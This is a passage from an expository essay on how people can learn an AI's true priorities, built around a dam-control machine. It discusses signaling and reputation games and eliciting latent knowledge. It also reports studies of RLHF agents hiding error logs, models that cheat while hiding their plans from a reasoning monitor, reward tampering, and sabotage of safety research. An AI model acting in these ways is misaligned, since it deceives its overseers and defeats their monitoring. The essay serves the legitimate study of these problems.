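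If b is above zero, the machine can't credibly report the exact value of t. Suppose b is 0.05 and the engineers take its reports literally. When t is 0.5, the machine will report 0.55. Engineers who expect this will subtract 0.05, so the machine will add more, and so on. But the machine can still credibly report which of several ranges t falls in, and the engineers then open the gate to the midpoint of that range.

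This works if the machine never gains by naming the wrong range. When t is exactly on the boundary between two ranges, the machine must be indifferent between them, so its ideal opening (the boundary plus b) must lie halfway between their midpoints. Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. With N ranges, the extra lengths add up to 2bN(N − 1), which must be less than 1 to leave room for the first range.

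- If b = 1/20, three ranges use up 0.6 and four would need 1.2, so there are at most three informative messages. The ranges share the remaining 0.4 equally, which puts the boundaries at about 0.133 and 0.467. The engineers open the gate to 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733.
- If b = 1/4, even two ranges would use up the whole interval and leave nothing for the first. No message is informative.

The low ranges are narrower. A machine that prefers open gates has less reason to claim falsely that the gate should stay nearly shut, so the engineers learn more from that claim.

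With three messages, the machine's advice cuts the engineers' average loss from 0.083 to 0.016, but both sides would do better still with full honesty. The machine's own average loss is 0.018 with three messages, and it would be only 0.0025 if the machine could always report t exactly and be believed. The engineers can't simply believe its reports, because they know it would then have a reason to exaggerate.

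*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the field, explains that under some further assumptions, closer interests allow more informative messages, which both sides prefer. But there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. In this equilibrium, the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to put any information into them.

This is rather circular as a way to discover a machine's priorities, because how much the questioner can learn from an answer depends on b, which is what the questioner wants to find out. Engineers who wrongly believe that b is zero will take the machine's numbers literally and open the gate too far, while those who wrongly believe that b is 1/4 will ignore useful advice.

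Asking the machine directly whether it cares about the farm is even less informative. Sobel notes that cheap talk can convey something only if different kinds of sender want the receiver to do different things. Able and less able job applicants all want the highest wage, so they all send whichever message brings it, and the employer learns nothing. A careful dam machine and an indifferent one probably both want to stay in charge of the gates. If so, both will say they care about the farm.

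Proof helps a great deal when the sender can prove what it knows, can't lie, and always wants to look as good as possible. A sender with the best news will prove it. The sender with the next best news will then prove that, to avoid being mistaken for something worse, and so on down until silence counts as bad news. So if such a machine could hand over its sensor logs and refused, the engineers could infer that the logs would make it look bad.

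Some facts can be proved in only one direction, however. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show by playing that she is at least that good, but she can't show that she is no better, because she might be holding back. A machine can likewise prove that it can foresee floods, but it will have much more trouble proving that it failed to foresee one.

### Friend or enemy

In the model with the gate, the engineers know how the machine's interests differ from theirs. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) drops that assumption. One party has to decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge only by what the other does. An informant becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. But as Salonen and Wiberg (1987) summarise the idea in *Reputation Pays*, an enemy also has an incentive to behave like a friend to get more opportunities later, and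 partnerships last until one party exploits the other's trust.

Salonen and Wiberg work through a related game, which they adapt from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board fills a post for each of five terms. A safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. An ambitious candidate is worth 1 in a term when he behaves well and 0 when he behaves badly. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that he is reliable, meaning that he prefers to behave well. Otherwise he prefers to behave badly, but he also likes having the post. If there were only one term, the board would pick the safe candidate. With five terms, the following strategies are in equilibrium:

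- In terms 1 to 3, the board appoints the ambitious candidate, and he behaves well whether or not he is reliable. The board learns nothing, so its belief stays at one in three.
- In term 4, an unreliable candidate behaves well half the time. If the board sees good behaviour, its belief rises to (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/2.
- In term 5, an unreliable candidate behaves badly. The board appoints him half the time if term 4 went well, and otherwise chooses the safe candidate.

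So after four perfect terms, the board still thinks he is as likely to be unreliable as reliable. Surprisingly, the board does well out of this. It can expect a total of about 4.17 over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from always appointing the safe candidate, because even an unreliable man does three terms of good work to protect his reputation. Salonen and Wiberg remark that the board should be glad not to know his true type.

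A river authority could take some comfort from this if every year mattered about equally. But if the machine does so well that the authority eventually gives it every dam in the country, the last term is worth far more than the earlier ones, and a few years of good service don't make up for losing it. Summing up this line of work, Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that early trust-building typically comes before exploitation, which destroys the trust. In their own model, a spy avoids using secret information for a while to look ignorant, so the target acts more openly. Bostrom's AI that fails hard tests on purpose would gain in the same way.

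### The diamond and the camera

Economists usually take the speaker's motives as given. Unlike the board in the example, the developers of a machine can shape its motives by training it. Perhaps they could train it to answer honestly.

Getting honest answers this way would help a lot, even if the questions were only about facts. If the town-first machine honestly reported that it puts the chance of a dam failure at 0.005, an onlooker who saw the open spillway could work out that the machine gives the town more than 0.02 / 0.005 = 4 times the weight it gives the farm.

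In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why such training might fail. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery that people don't know how to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best.

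One way to get a nice video is to tamper with the camera so that it goes on showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. The people watching see only a diamond on a pedestal. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't have worked out what the camera would show once it stopped showing the room.

The developers could add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, hoping it would also answer honestly in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing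 the video and the actions, and reports that.

| What happens | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It has gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after crudely covering the camera, and people notice | It has gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after subtly altering the video | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

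People can supply correct answers only for cases like the first three. The two reporters give identical answers in all of them, so they get the same score, and even ten thousand more examples like these wouldn't distinguish them. They differ only in the last case, which is the one the developers needed a reporter for.

Human labeling errors make this problem worse. If people label a case of subtle tampering "Yes", the human simulator reproduces the error and scores higher than the direct translator, which is penalized for answering correctly.

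Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors, which would help, but they don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. They find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the translator rather than the human simulator, since the predictor already models the situation, which is the hard part. But they argue that nobody knows which one would result, and they want a method that works even in the worst case.

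### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues formalized this worry as a theorem in 2026. In their main example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Nobody has an instrument for measuring sunshine. The reporter may still be able to guess whether the sun was shining, because sunshine affects the other measurements, but its developers can't check its answer against the truth.

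An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the value that the agent considers most probable. An answer can therefore be honest without being truthful. For example, a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes may ignore an accurate report and honestly but incorrectly disallow a good goal. For a very capable agent with enough information, the honest answer and the truthful answer are the same, because its best guesses are correct. Rewarding such an agent for true answers might therefore seem enough to make it honest.

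However, somebody has to decide which answers are true. Suppose the weather developers judge sunshine from the temperature, and happen to be right on every day in the training data. The reporter could learn to say whether the sun was shining, or it could learn to say what the developers would think. On a warm but overcast day, unlike any in the training data, the first reporter would say the sun wasn't shining and the second would say it was. Friedl and colleagues make the same point about computer code. If an engineer labels programs as correct or incorrect and never makes a mistake in training, an AI that learns from these labels might still copy the engineer's judgement when it meets a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot.

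The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess.
- Its best guesses are always right in training, but wrong in at least one situation outside it.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that perform perfectly in training, so that for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The training may then produce an "evaluation simulator", which is the paper's more general name for the human simulator, instead of an honest agent.

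The proof constructs a bad agent whose only goal is to match the evaluator, and which pursues that goal perfectly in every situation. In training, matching the evaluator and giving the most probably true answer earn the same reward, so this agent gets a perfect score. A method that doesn't distinguish between perfect scorers provides no basis for rejecting it. When the evaluator gets something wrong outside training, the agent repeats the error even though it knows better.

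According to a companion theorem, if evaluators make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs perfectly is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful. If the weather developers occasionally press the wrong button, the reporter still earns the most reward by telling the truth. But if they always mark warm days as sunny, the reporter earns more by calling those days sunny too.

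In the paper's setup, the agent and the people share the same concepts, every question has a clear meaning, and the agent is never wrong about what it observes. Honesty would probably be harder to train without these assumptions. The theorem covers only questions about facts in the environment, but the problem could extend to motives. If people reward a machine's account of its own priorities whenever they find it convincing, the machine may learn to give convincing accounts whether or not they are true.

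The conclusion is also weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. Friedl and colleagues prove that no method of this kind is certain to produce an honest agent, but they don't say how likely it is to fail. A method that worked 99 times in 100 would be consistent with the theorem. Real training methods probably also find some solutions more readily than others. If honest translation is simpler than simulating a human being, they might find the honest solution nearly every time, though nobody has proved that they would.

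The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine more than behaviour. Two agents that give identical answers may work differently inside, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using techniques that read internal states to give feedback.

Another idea is to reward honesty. In one kind of auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the object is worth to you. Scoring rules similarly reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. Friedl and colleagues explain that these methods solve a different problem. The auctioneer has to hand over the object each time, while the developers want an agent that answers honestly even when it gets nothing in return. Scoring rules also need the true outcome, and nobody can observe whether the dam would have failed with the gate shut.

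### Training on a partial view

The trouble arises when people can't answer the questions they ask a machine, and also when they judge its work after seeing only part of it.

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In a simple version, people compare two attempts at a task and pick the better one. A program uses many such choices to estimate how much reward each attempt should get, and the model learns to maximise that reward. If the raters see everything that happened, and pick the better attempt more reliably when the difference is bigger, enough comparisons reveal which behaviour is best.

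Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the raters see only part of it. The raters form a belief about what probably happened, and judge each attempt by its expected value under that belief. RLHF then teaches the model to do whatever looks best. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this goes wrong. Both compare the behaviour that RLHF favours with the behaviour that is really best:

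- Deceptive inflation: the raters overestimate the model's results by more on average, and its behaviour looks better to them.
- Overjustification: the raters underestimate the results by less on average, but the results are really worse.

Overjustification occurs when a model gives up too much to prove that it has done well. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting with their supervisor going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

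They prove that if what the raters see depends only on what happened, with no random noise, then at least one of these two failures is present whenever RLHF favours behaviour that isn't really best over behaviour that is.

In their main example, an AI agent has installed the drivers for a graphics chip and must decide whether to install CUDA as well. It can stop, try the installation in the normal way, or try it with a command that hides any error message. The raters see only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1, and a successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failed one subtracts 5, and hiding the error subtracts 1 more because the user dislikes not being told about it.

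Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, the raters think it equally likely that the agent stopped there (worth 1) and that it hid a failure (worth 1 − 6 = −5). They therefore value that log at −2.

| What the agent does next | What it is really worth | How it looks to the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
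| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

The agent should log its errors, but RLHF will teach it to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, since the raters overestimate the agent's work by 1.5 on average. They already think there is an even chance that a log showing no errors hides a failure, but with these numbers they would have to be more than 83% sure of it before hiding errors stopped increasing the agent's reward.

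Greater suspicion causes a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the raters are 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The agent should now stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But stopping produces a silent log, which the raters value at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying the installation and logging the likely failure is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and the raters value it correctly. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

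The agent in this example has no hostile aims. It learned to hide errors because its raters preferred the resulting logs. Someone who caught it hiding an error would still struggle to tell what it cares about, especially since a helpful assistant may also have reasons to interfere with what its user sees.

### When feedback settles what people value

The training method is partly at fault because it treats the raters as if they had seen everything. Lang and colleagues ask what a better method could learn if it were given exactly what the raters believe on seeing each log. In some cases it could work out the value of every course of action, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best, but in others no number of comparisons would be enough.

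The CUDA example is one of the bad cases. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so the raters' choices reveal only the average value they give to the two possibilities. Suppose the raters think both are equally likely, and each is really worth 11. Values of 111 with the command and −89 without it have the same average and would lead to the same choices. A program that inferred those values would teach the agent to use the command every time.

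In the paper's second example, the raters' other choices remove the ambiguity. An agent installs Python, a programming language, and may then install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log, so it looks the same as stopping after Python. But the raters also compare two failed NumPy installations, one with Python in place and one without, and their choices show how much they value Python. If they are 90% sure that a log with no trace of NumPy means it was installed, and they value that log at 4.5 more than Python alone, then NumPy must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 to them.

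Feedback is enough if no change to the values, apart from adding a constant, leaves the raters' expected value the same for every possible log. The only changes that count are those that could come from giving each state a fixed value, because the model defines the worth of a course of action by the values of the states along the way. If such a change exists, no amount of feedback can rule it out without a further assumption.

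Lang and colleagues tried the better method with a simulated rater in four small cases where ordinary RLHF failed. It found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of these to luck because ambiguity remained. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. Small mistakes about the raters' beliefs do only limited damage when there is no ambiguity, but when there is some, a method that fits the feedback perfectly can produce worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF.

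This remedy would be hard to apply to the dam machine, because the developers would have to know what the engineers believe when they see each possible set of readings, including what they suspect the machine is leaving out. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, and suggest modelling only people's expectations about the features they care about. That seems more practical, but the machine may know about a feature that the engineers have never heard of but would care about if they had.

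### What happened when people tried it

Lang and colleagues cite two experiments from 2024 in which this happened in real language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues trained models to win the approval of raters who had only a few minutes to check an answer about a long text or a piece of code. The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Raters approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the code. In the other experiment, Denison and colleagues found that a model that had learned simple ways of gaming its training sometimes went on to tamper with the program that computed its reward.

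Those models are long out of date, but later studies found the same pattern in more capable ones. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on coding tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it was about to cheat. They used a second model to monitor this reasoning and penalised the first model when it mentioned cheating. With enough of this training, the first model stopped mentioning its plans but kept cheating. Its reasoning looked better to the monitor, much as the silent log looks better to Lang and colleagues' raters.

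Later that year, researchers at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, including trying to sabotage AI safety research. After ordinary feedback training on chat-style questions, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks by itself.

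The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident. They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the other misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated and earned rewards for it, just as the first version had.

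## Priorities about things for which people have no concepts

Suppose training has worked, and the dam machine answers every question honestly. An engineer asks why it opened the spillway. It replies that a certain property of the river had fallen to 0.31, and that flooding the farm would bring it back above 0.4. She asks what the property is, and the machine gives her a formula and the nine thousand readings it combines. She can check the arithmetic, but she still doesn't know what the number measures or why it matters if it falls.

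More data wouldn't help her, because she already has all of it. An honest direct translator wouldn't help either, because humans have no term for this property.

The engineer is better off if the machine values the property only as a means to something else. If low values lead to floods, she can treat the number as a warning sign and check whether floods follow, just as a sailor can heed a falling barometer without knowing what air pressure is. But if the machine values the property for its own sake, she has no such outcome to check. She could measure exactly what the machine cares about and still have no idea whether it was worth sacrificing a farm.

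### Humans who serve ants

Nobody can give a direct example of something people can't conceive of. The computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, avoids this problem by putting humans in the machine's place. He supposes that ants have somehow bound humans to serve the ants' interests, as ants understand them, and writes seven short "memoirs" by the humans. Each follows a different rule, and many of the rules resemble real proposals for controlling AI.

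A rule that limits a superior mind to tasks its masters can name wastes most of its abilities. In the first memoir, the humans do jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters, and do them well, but they take no interest in anything else. When the ants start dying in large numbers, nobody knows what to do because nobody has studied disease.

In the second, the humans have more freedom, and they are driven by the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them next to the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans. In the usual stories about badly chosen goals, such as the machine that turns everything into paperclips, people can at least see afterwards what they should have expected. The ants couldn't have foreseen the farms,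 and nobody can explain the farms to them afterwards. They would also badly misjudge the humans' priorities, taking the humans who treat them worst to be the most devoted, because an ant only ever sees an anteater and then a human rushing to kill it.

The humans in the third memoir can study whatever they like in their spare time, but their work for the ants stays much the same. They identify a deadly fungus but go on building bridges. Conitzer suggests that this could result from training by demonstration, or from a rule against acting on theories that the ants can't understand. The humans would act the same way whether or not they were sorry about the dying ants.

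In the fourth, the humans are allowed only to give information. They eventually manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless against the fungus. Conitzer compares this to AI that only answers questions, such as the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed. Such an AI can help people only with what they can understand.

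In the fifth memoir, the humans can act on their theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony and keep other ants from following. They can't develop an antifungal, because no ant could understand what it was, and many colonies collapse. The same restriction rules out anteater farms, but it may not prevent every abuse, since the humans could still lead ants towards an anteater to rescue them at the last moment.

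In the sixth, the humans may change anything except what the ants hold sacred, above all the anthill. They cover Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, which don't know what a planet is. Perhaps the ants would have liked to live on other planets too, even in slightly different hills, but the rule forbids it. Some sacred concepts may also not match anything real. Conitzer mentions people who care what happens to ghosts, which poses a problem for an artificial mind that knows ghosts don't exist.

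In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what ants would want if they could understand what humans understand, having long ago given up asking them. The narrator helps to build spaceships that carry ants at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. After some controversy, the Council decided that the ants would probably like this, though an ant on board knows at most that something has taken it away from its hill. Conitzer doubts that there is an answer to what ants would want, because ants that could understand the question would have to be quite different from ants. If the Council simply maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

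Conitzer is careful about how much the analogy can prove. He doesn't claim to have covered every possible rule, and he asks readers not to take the details too seriously. He assumes that somebody could enforce each rule, and asks only whether the result would be desirable. Unlike the ants, people would design the mind that serves them. He also excludes merging humans with machines. Most importantly, he accepts that future AI may not surpass us as far as we surpass ants. It might be far ahead of us in only some abilities, or only a little ahead in all of them, in which case people could still contribute usefully to decisions with a lot of effort and help.

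This is a big concession. Unlike ants, people can ask for a simpler explanation or write a textbook. They also know, as ants presumably don't, that they might be missing something, which is why they can argue about rules like these.

### What people would want if they knew more

Philosophers have long asked the Council's question about human beings. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, defines what is good for a person, A, with the help of an imaginary adviser, A+. A+ is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances. Something is good for A if A+ would want himself to want it if he were in A's place. What A+ wants for himself as he is doesn't matter, because his needs are different. For example, he doesn't want more information, since he already has it all.

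Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Someone who brought Lonnie water when he asked for milk would serve his interests but ignore his request.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a similar idea to AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A and his "volition" is for box B. He proposes that a very powerful AI should start from humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wished to be. "Coherent" means the AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. It leaves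 options open where the wishes depend on choices humanity hasn't made yet. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes this as a goal only for developers who are extremely confident they can give an AI complicated goals.

Yudkowsky also measures how far an extrapolated wish is from the person who supposedly has it:

- At a short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained it. Fred and the diamond are an example.
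- At a medium distance, the person would need a long education and a lot of argument, and would then find it obvious.
- At a long distance, the person finds the wish incomprehensible, and not merely annoying or outrageous.

### When the better-informed selves disagree

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel rejects the view that what is good for us depends on what we would want with full information, calling it unworkable. An essay on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, summarises four of his objections and applies them to Yudkowsky's proposal.

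People's outlooks change over their lives, so a person has many possible informed selves, whose advice may conflict. Choosing one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires some way to weigh them against each other.

Two more objections concern how the adviser would learn what different lives are like. If some lives can be judged only by living them, the adviser has to live each one, perhaps forgetting the earlier ones each time so that they don't affect how it experiences the next. When all the memories come back, the adviser may no longer be able to judge lives it experienced so differently, and may even go mad.

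Finally, an adviser used to perfection might decide that the limited person it was based on would be better off dead, much as we might despair at the thought of living with severe brain damage.

The LessWrong essay replies that Yudkowsky needs only a good enough way for an AI to discover what people value, not a definition of value. It suggests simulating many versions of a person as a parliament whose members vote and trade with one another, an idea it takes from Bostrom. The conflicting selves can then reach a decision without any of them having to live every life. But they may still misjudge lives they haven't lived, and if most of the possible selves are mad, a randomly selected parliament could be mad too. The essay acknowledges that the model doesn't clearly answer the worry about being better off dead.

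Connie Rosati objects that an ideal adviser might be a stranger to the person being advised. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's 1995 paper, gives the example of a woman who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand the harm fully. If the woman has no empathy herself, she may care no more about the adviser's wishes than a person who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary self who is obsessed with it.

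Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of resolute insensitivity changes who you are, unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin answers that Rosati hasn't shown this to be impossible. Rosati's arguments also apply only to an adviser who knows everything, and not to one who knows as much as the person herself could know. The second adviser would be less of a stranger, but it couldn't speak for anyone about something that people are unable to understand.

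### How a faithful machine could look unfaithful

Suppose the river authority tells the machine to do what the people of the valley would want if they knew what it knows, and the machine obeys perfectly. If it floods the farm because of a leak, an engineer can show the farmer the leak. If understanding the reason takes a degree in hydrology, the farmer will be angry for a few years and may then accept the decision. But if the machine floods the farm to satisfy a wish that nobody in the valley can understand, the people who asked for this will see a ruined crop and a machine that won't listen to them, just as they would if it had never cared what they wanted.

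Even a good outcome could appal people. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that the federal government had ended slavery, and interracial marriage would disgust even most abolitionists. He expects that something about a good future would similarly horrify people today. He considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but a judge from 1800 might well have rejected the America of 2000.

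In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) asks when it would be reasonable to follow advice from a fully informed version of yourself. If you got a message that claimed to be from her, you would have to believe that she really is a version of you, that she is fully informed and rational, that she wants you to follow the advice, and that she has a good reason to want this. If she tells you not to drink from a glass of petrol that you think is gin, you can have the liquid tested. But if she tells you to want vanilla ice cream, and you have only ever eaten chocolate, nothing you already care about gives you a reason to agree. Shemmer thinks that advice must be justifiable to you, or at least to somebody you have good reason to trust, and that otherwise it "becomes an imposition". On this reading of Railton's theory, vanilla isn't part of your good, however much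 you would enjoy it, and Shemmer counts this against the theory.

A leak in the embankment is like the petrol, because the engineers can check for it and already care about the result. The unnamed property of the river is like the vanilla, except that the engineers have no equivalent of tasting it.

Yudkowsky's safeguard is to give incomprehensible wishes more power to prevent things than to make them happen. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, that may be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. Under a rule like this, the dam machine could refuse to drain a wetland for reasons nobody understood, but it couldn't flood a farm for such reasons. This seems sensible, although a machine that can veto anything without explanation still has a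 lot of power.

Conitzer adds that much depends on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, a far more intelligent mind might be better than we are at finding them. But he wonders whether people would accept the answer if it were, say, to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. People would object equally whether the machine had found a moral truth or just liked lizards.

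### Can anything be beyond human understanding?

All this assumes that a machine could have concepts that people can't acquire. In his 1974 paper "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", Davidson, best known here for the principle of charity, attacked a closely related assumption. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who can translate each other's languages share a conceptual scheme, so a completely alien scheme would need a language that we can't translate.
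2. Defenders of alien schemes say that such a language would fit the world in its own way. But for sentences to fit all the evidence is just for them to be true.
3. An alien scheme would therefore be a language that is largely true but untranslatable.
4. We can't make sense of truth in a language without the idea of translating it, so we can't make sense of an alien scheme either.

Davidson also considers languages that we can translate only in part. If your friend calls a passing ketch a yawl (a similar kind of boat), he may have mistaken one for the other, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. You can interpret him only because you agree about so much else. There may be no sharp line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs.

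If Davidson is right, engineers who couldn't translate anything in the machine would have no grounds for saying that it had concepts, let alone priorities. If they can translate most of it, they already share much of the machine's understanding of water, gates and farms, and can start learning the rest from there. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, applies the argument to language models. The theorist Beatrice Fazi had suggested that such a model, which has no senses, builds a self-contained world. Denson replies that its words concern the same world as ours, however imperfectly. Likewise, the machine's strange number still describes a river that everyone can see.

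But a concept can be about our world and still be too hard for us. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. We could translate their language, but they could never understand Gödel's theorem. The theorem would still be true if they were the only people in existence, and any of them who used reasoning like Davidson's to deny that there could be truths they could never understand would be wrong. Nagel thinks we could be in the same position relative to some higher mind. This seems right, and it is consistent with Davidson's point that we would need some translation to recognise such a mind.

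The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans can in principle understand anything that can be explained. He reasons that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory, and so can a person with enough paper. A superior mind could therefore differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can add to both with technology. Deutsch thinks that calling something inexplicable to us is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

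The weak step in this argument is the move from computing to understanding. The engineer who checked the machine's formula computed it correctly without understanding it. Deutsch also relies on people's ability to keep creating new explanations. The growth of science is good evidence for that ability, but it can't show that the ability has no limit. Conitzer doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important is beyond us. He points out that physicists still have little intuitive understanding of quantum theory after a century. But they use it to make extremely accurate predictions, so this is at most a partial failure of understanding. Deutsch and Conitzer may disagree less than they seem to, since Deutsch allows for people enhancing their brains and Conitzer assumes that they don't.

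In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn named the limit that Deutsch denies. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and we can grasp things that monkeys can't, so it would be odd if we could grasp everything. McGinn argued that we are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, because we observe consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through perception, and neither leads us to the link between them. He may have given up too early, because scientists often form concepts of things they can neither perceive nor introspect, such as quarks, by looking for the best explanation of what they observe.

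Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" describes another kind of limit. We could learn every physical fact about how a bat navigates by sonar and still not know what sonar is like for the bat. If a machine valued some experience that only minds like its own can have, we might be able to describe that priority in full without ever understanding its appeal. A machine could also fail to understand our experiences. Conitzer considers an AI that understands neuroscience far better than we do but has no experiences, and so doesn't know what it is like to be human. Such a machine could predict everything the farmer would say about losing the crop and still misjudge how bad the loss was.

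### Never, or not in time

Philosophers disagree about whether, as David Deutsch argues, people could understand anything that can be understood, but a river authority often has only a few hours to decide whether to open a spillway. If its engineers would need three years to understand the machine's reason for opening it, that debate makes no difference to this August's decision.

If people can eventually understand the machine's reasons, they can audit its old decisions. Suppose the machine moves the gates a thousand times a year, and the engineers can work through the reasons for only ten of those movements. If they choose the ten at random and the machine can't predict the choice, it risks being caught every time it acts on a bad reason. But if the reasons depend on concepts that people can never acquire, they can audit only the results.

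Even after five years of failure, people may not be able to tell whether a concept is beyond them or they need more time. Earlier successes give some reason for hope. Grandmasters learned concepts from a chess program, and within weeks of the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians were producing much shorter, though still incomplete, versions for human readers. But both groups knew what counted as success, whereas engineers studying the unnamed property wouldn't know whether it was worth caring about even after they had learned to recognise it. A machine with something to hide would also have a reason to discourage them from trying.

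If the harm is small and reversible, the authority could let the machine act on reasons that nobody yet understands. Otherwise, it could make the machine wait. Like the ban on acts that ants wouldn't recognise, this rule would sometimes forbid the only thing that could have helped.

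## How far debate, inspection and checking narrow the gap

If the river authority makes its machine wait before flooding a farm, the engineers can use the delay to find out whether the machine has a good reason. They could have a second machine argue against it, read its written reasoning or its internal states, try to learn its concepts, or check its answer by computer. These methods help with different gaps, and most reveal what a machine knows much better than what it cares about.

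### Two machines argue and a person decides

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debates in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. At the dam, one copy of the machine could argue that the embankment is leaking and another that it is sound. Each would have a reason to bring up sensor readings the other had left out, which helps with an observation gap. Debate may also help with an inference gap, if the debaters can break their arguments into steps the judge can follow. It does little about a concept gap, because the debaters have to use words the judge already knows.

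*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments that fit this pattern. Debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters had read a text hidden from the judge. Without hidden information, judges who read a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the question on their own.

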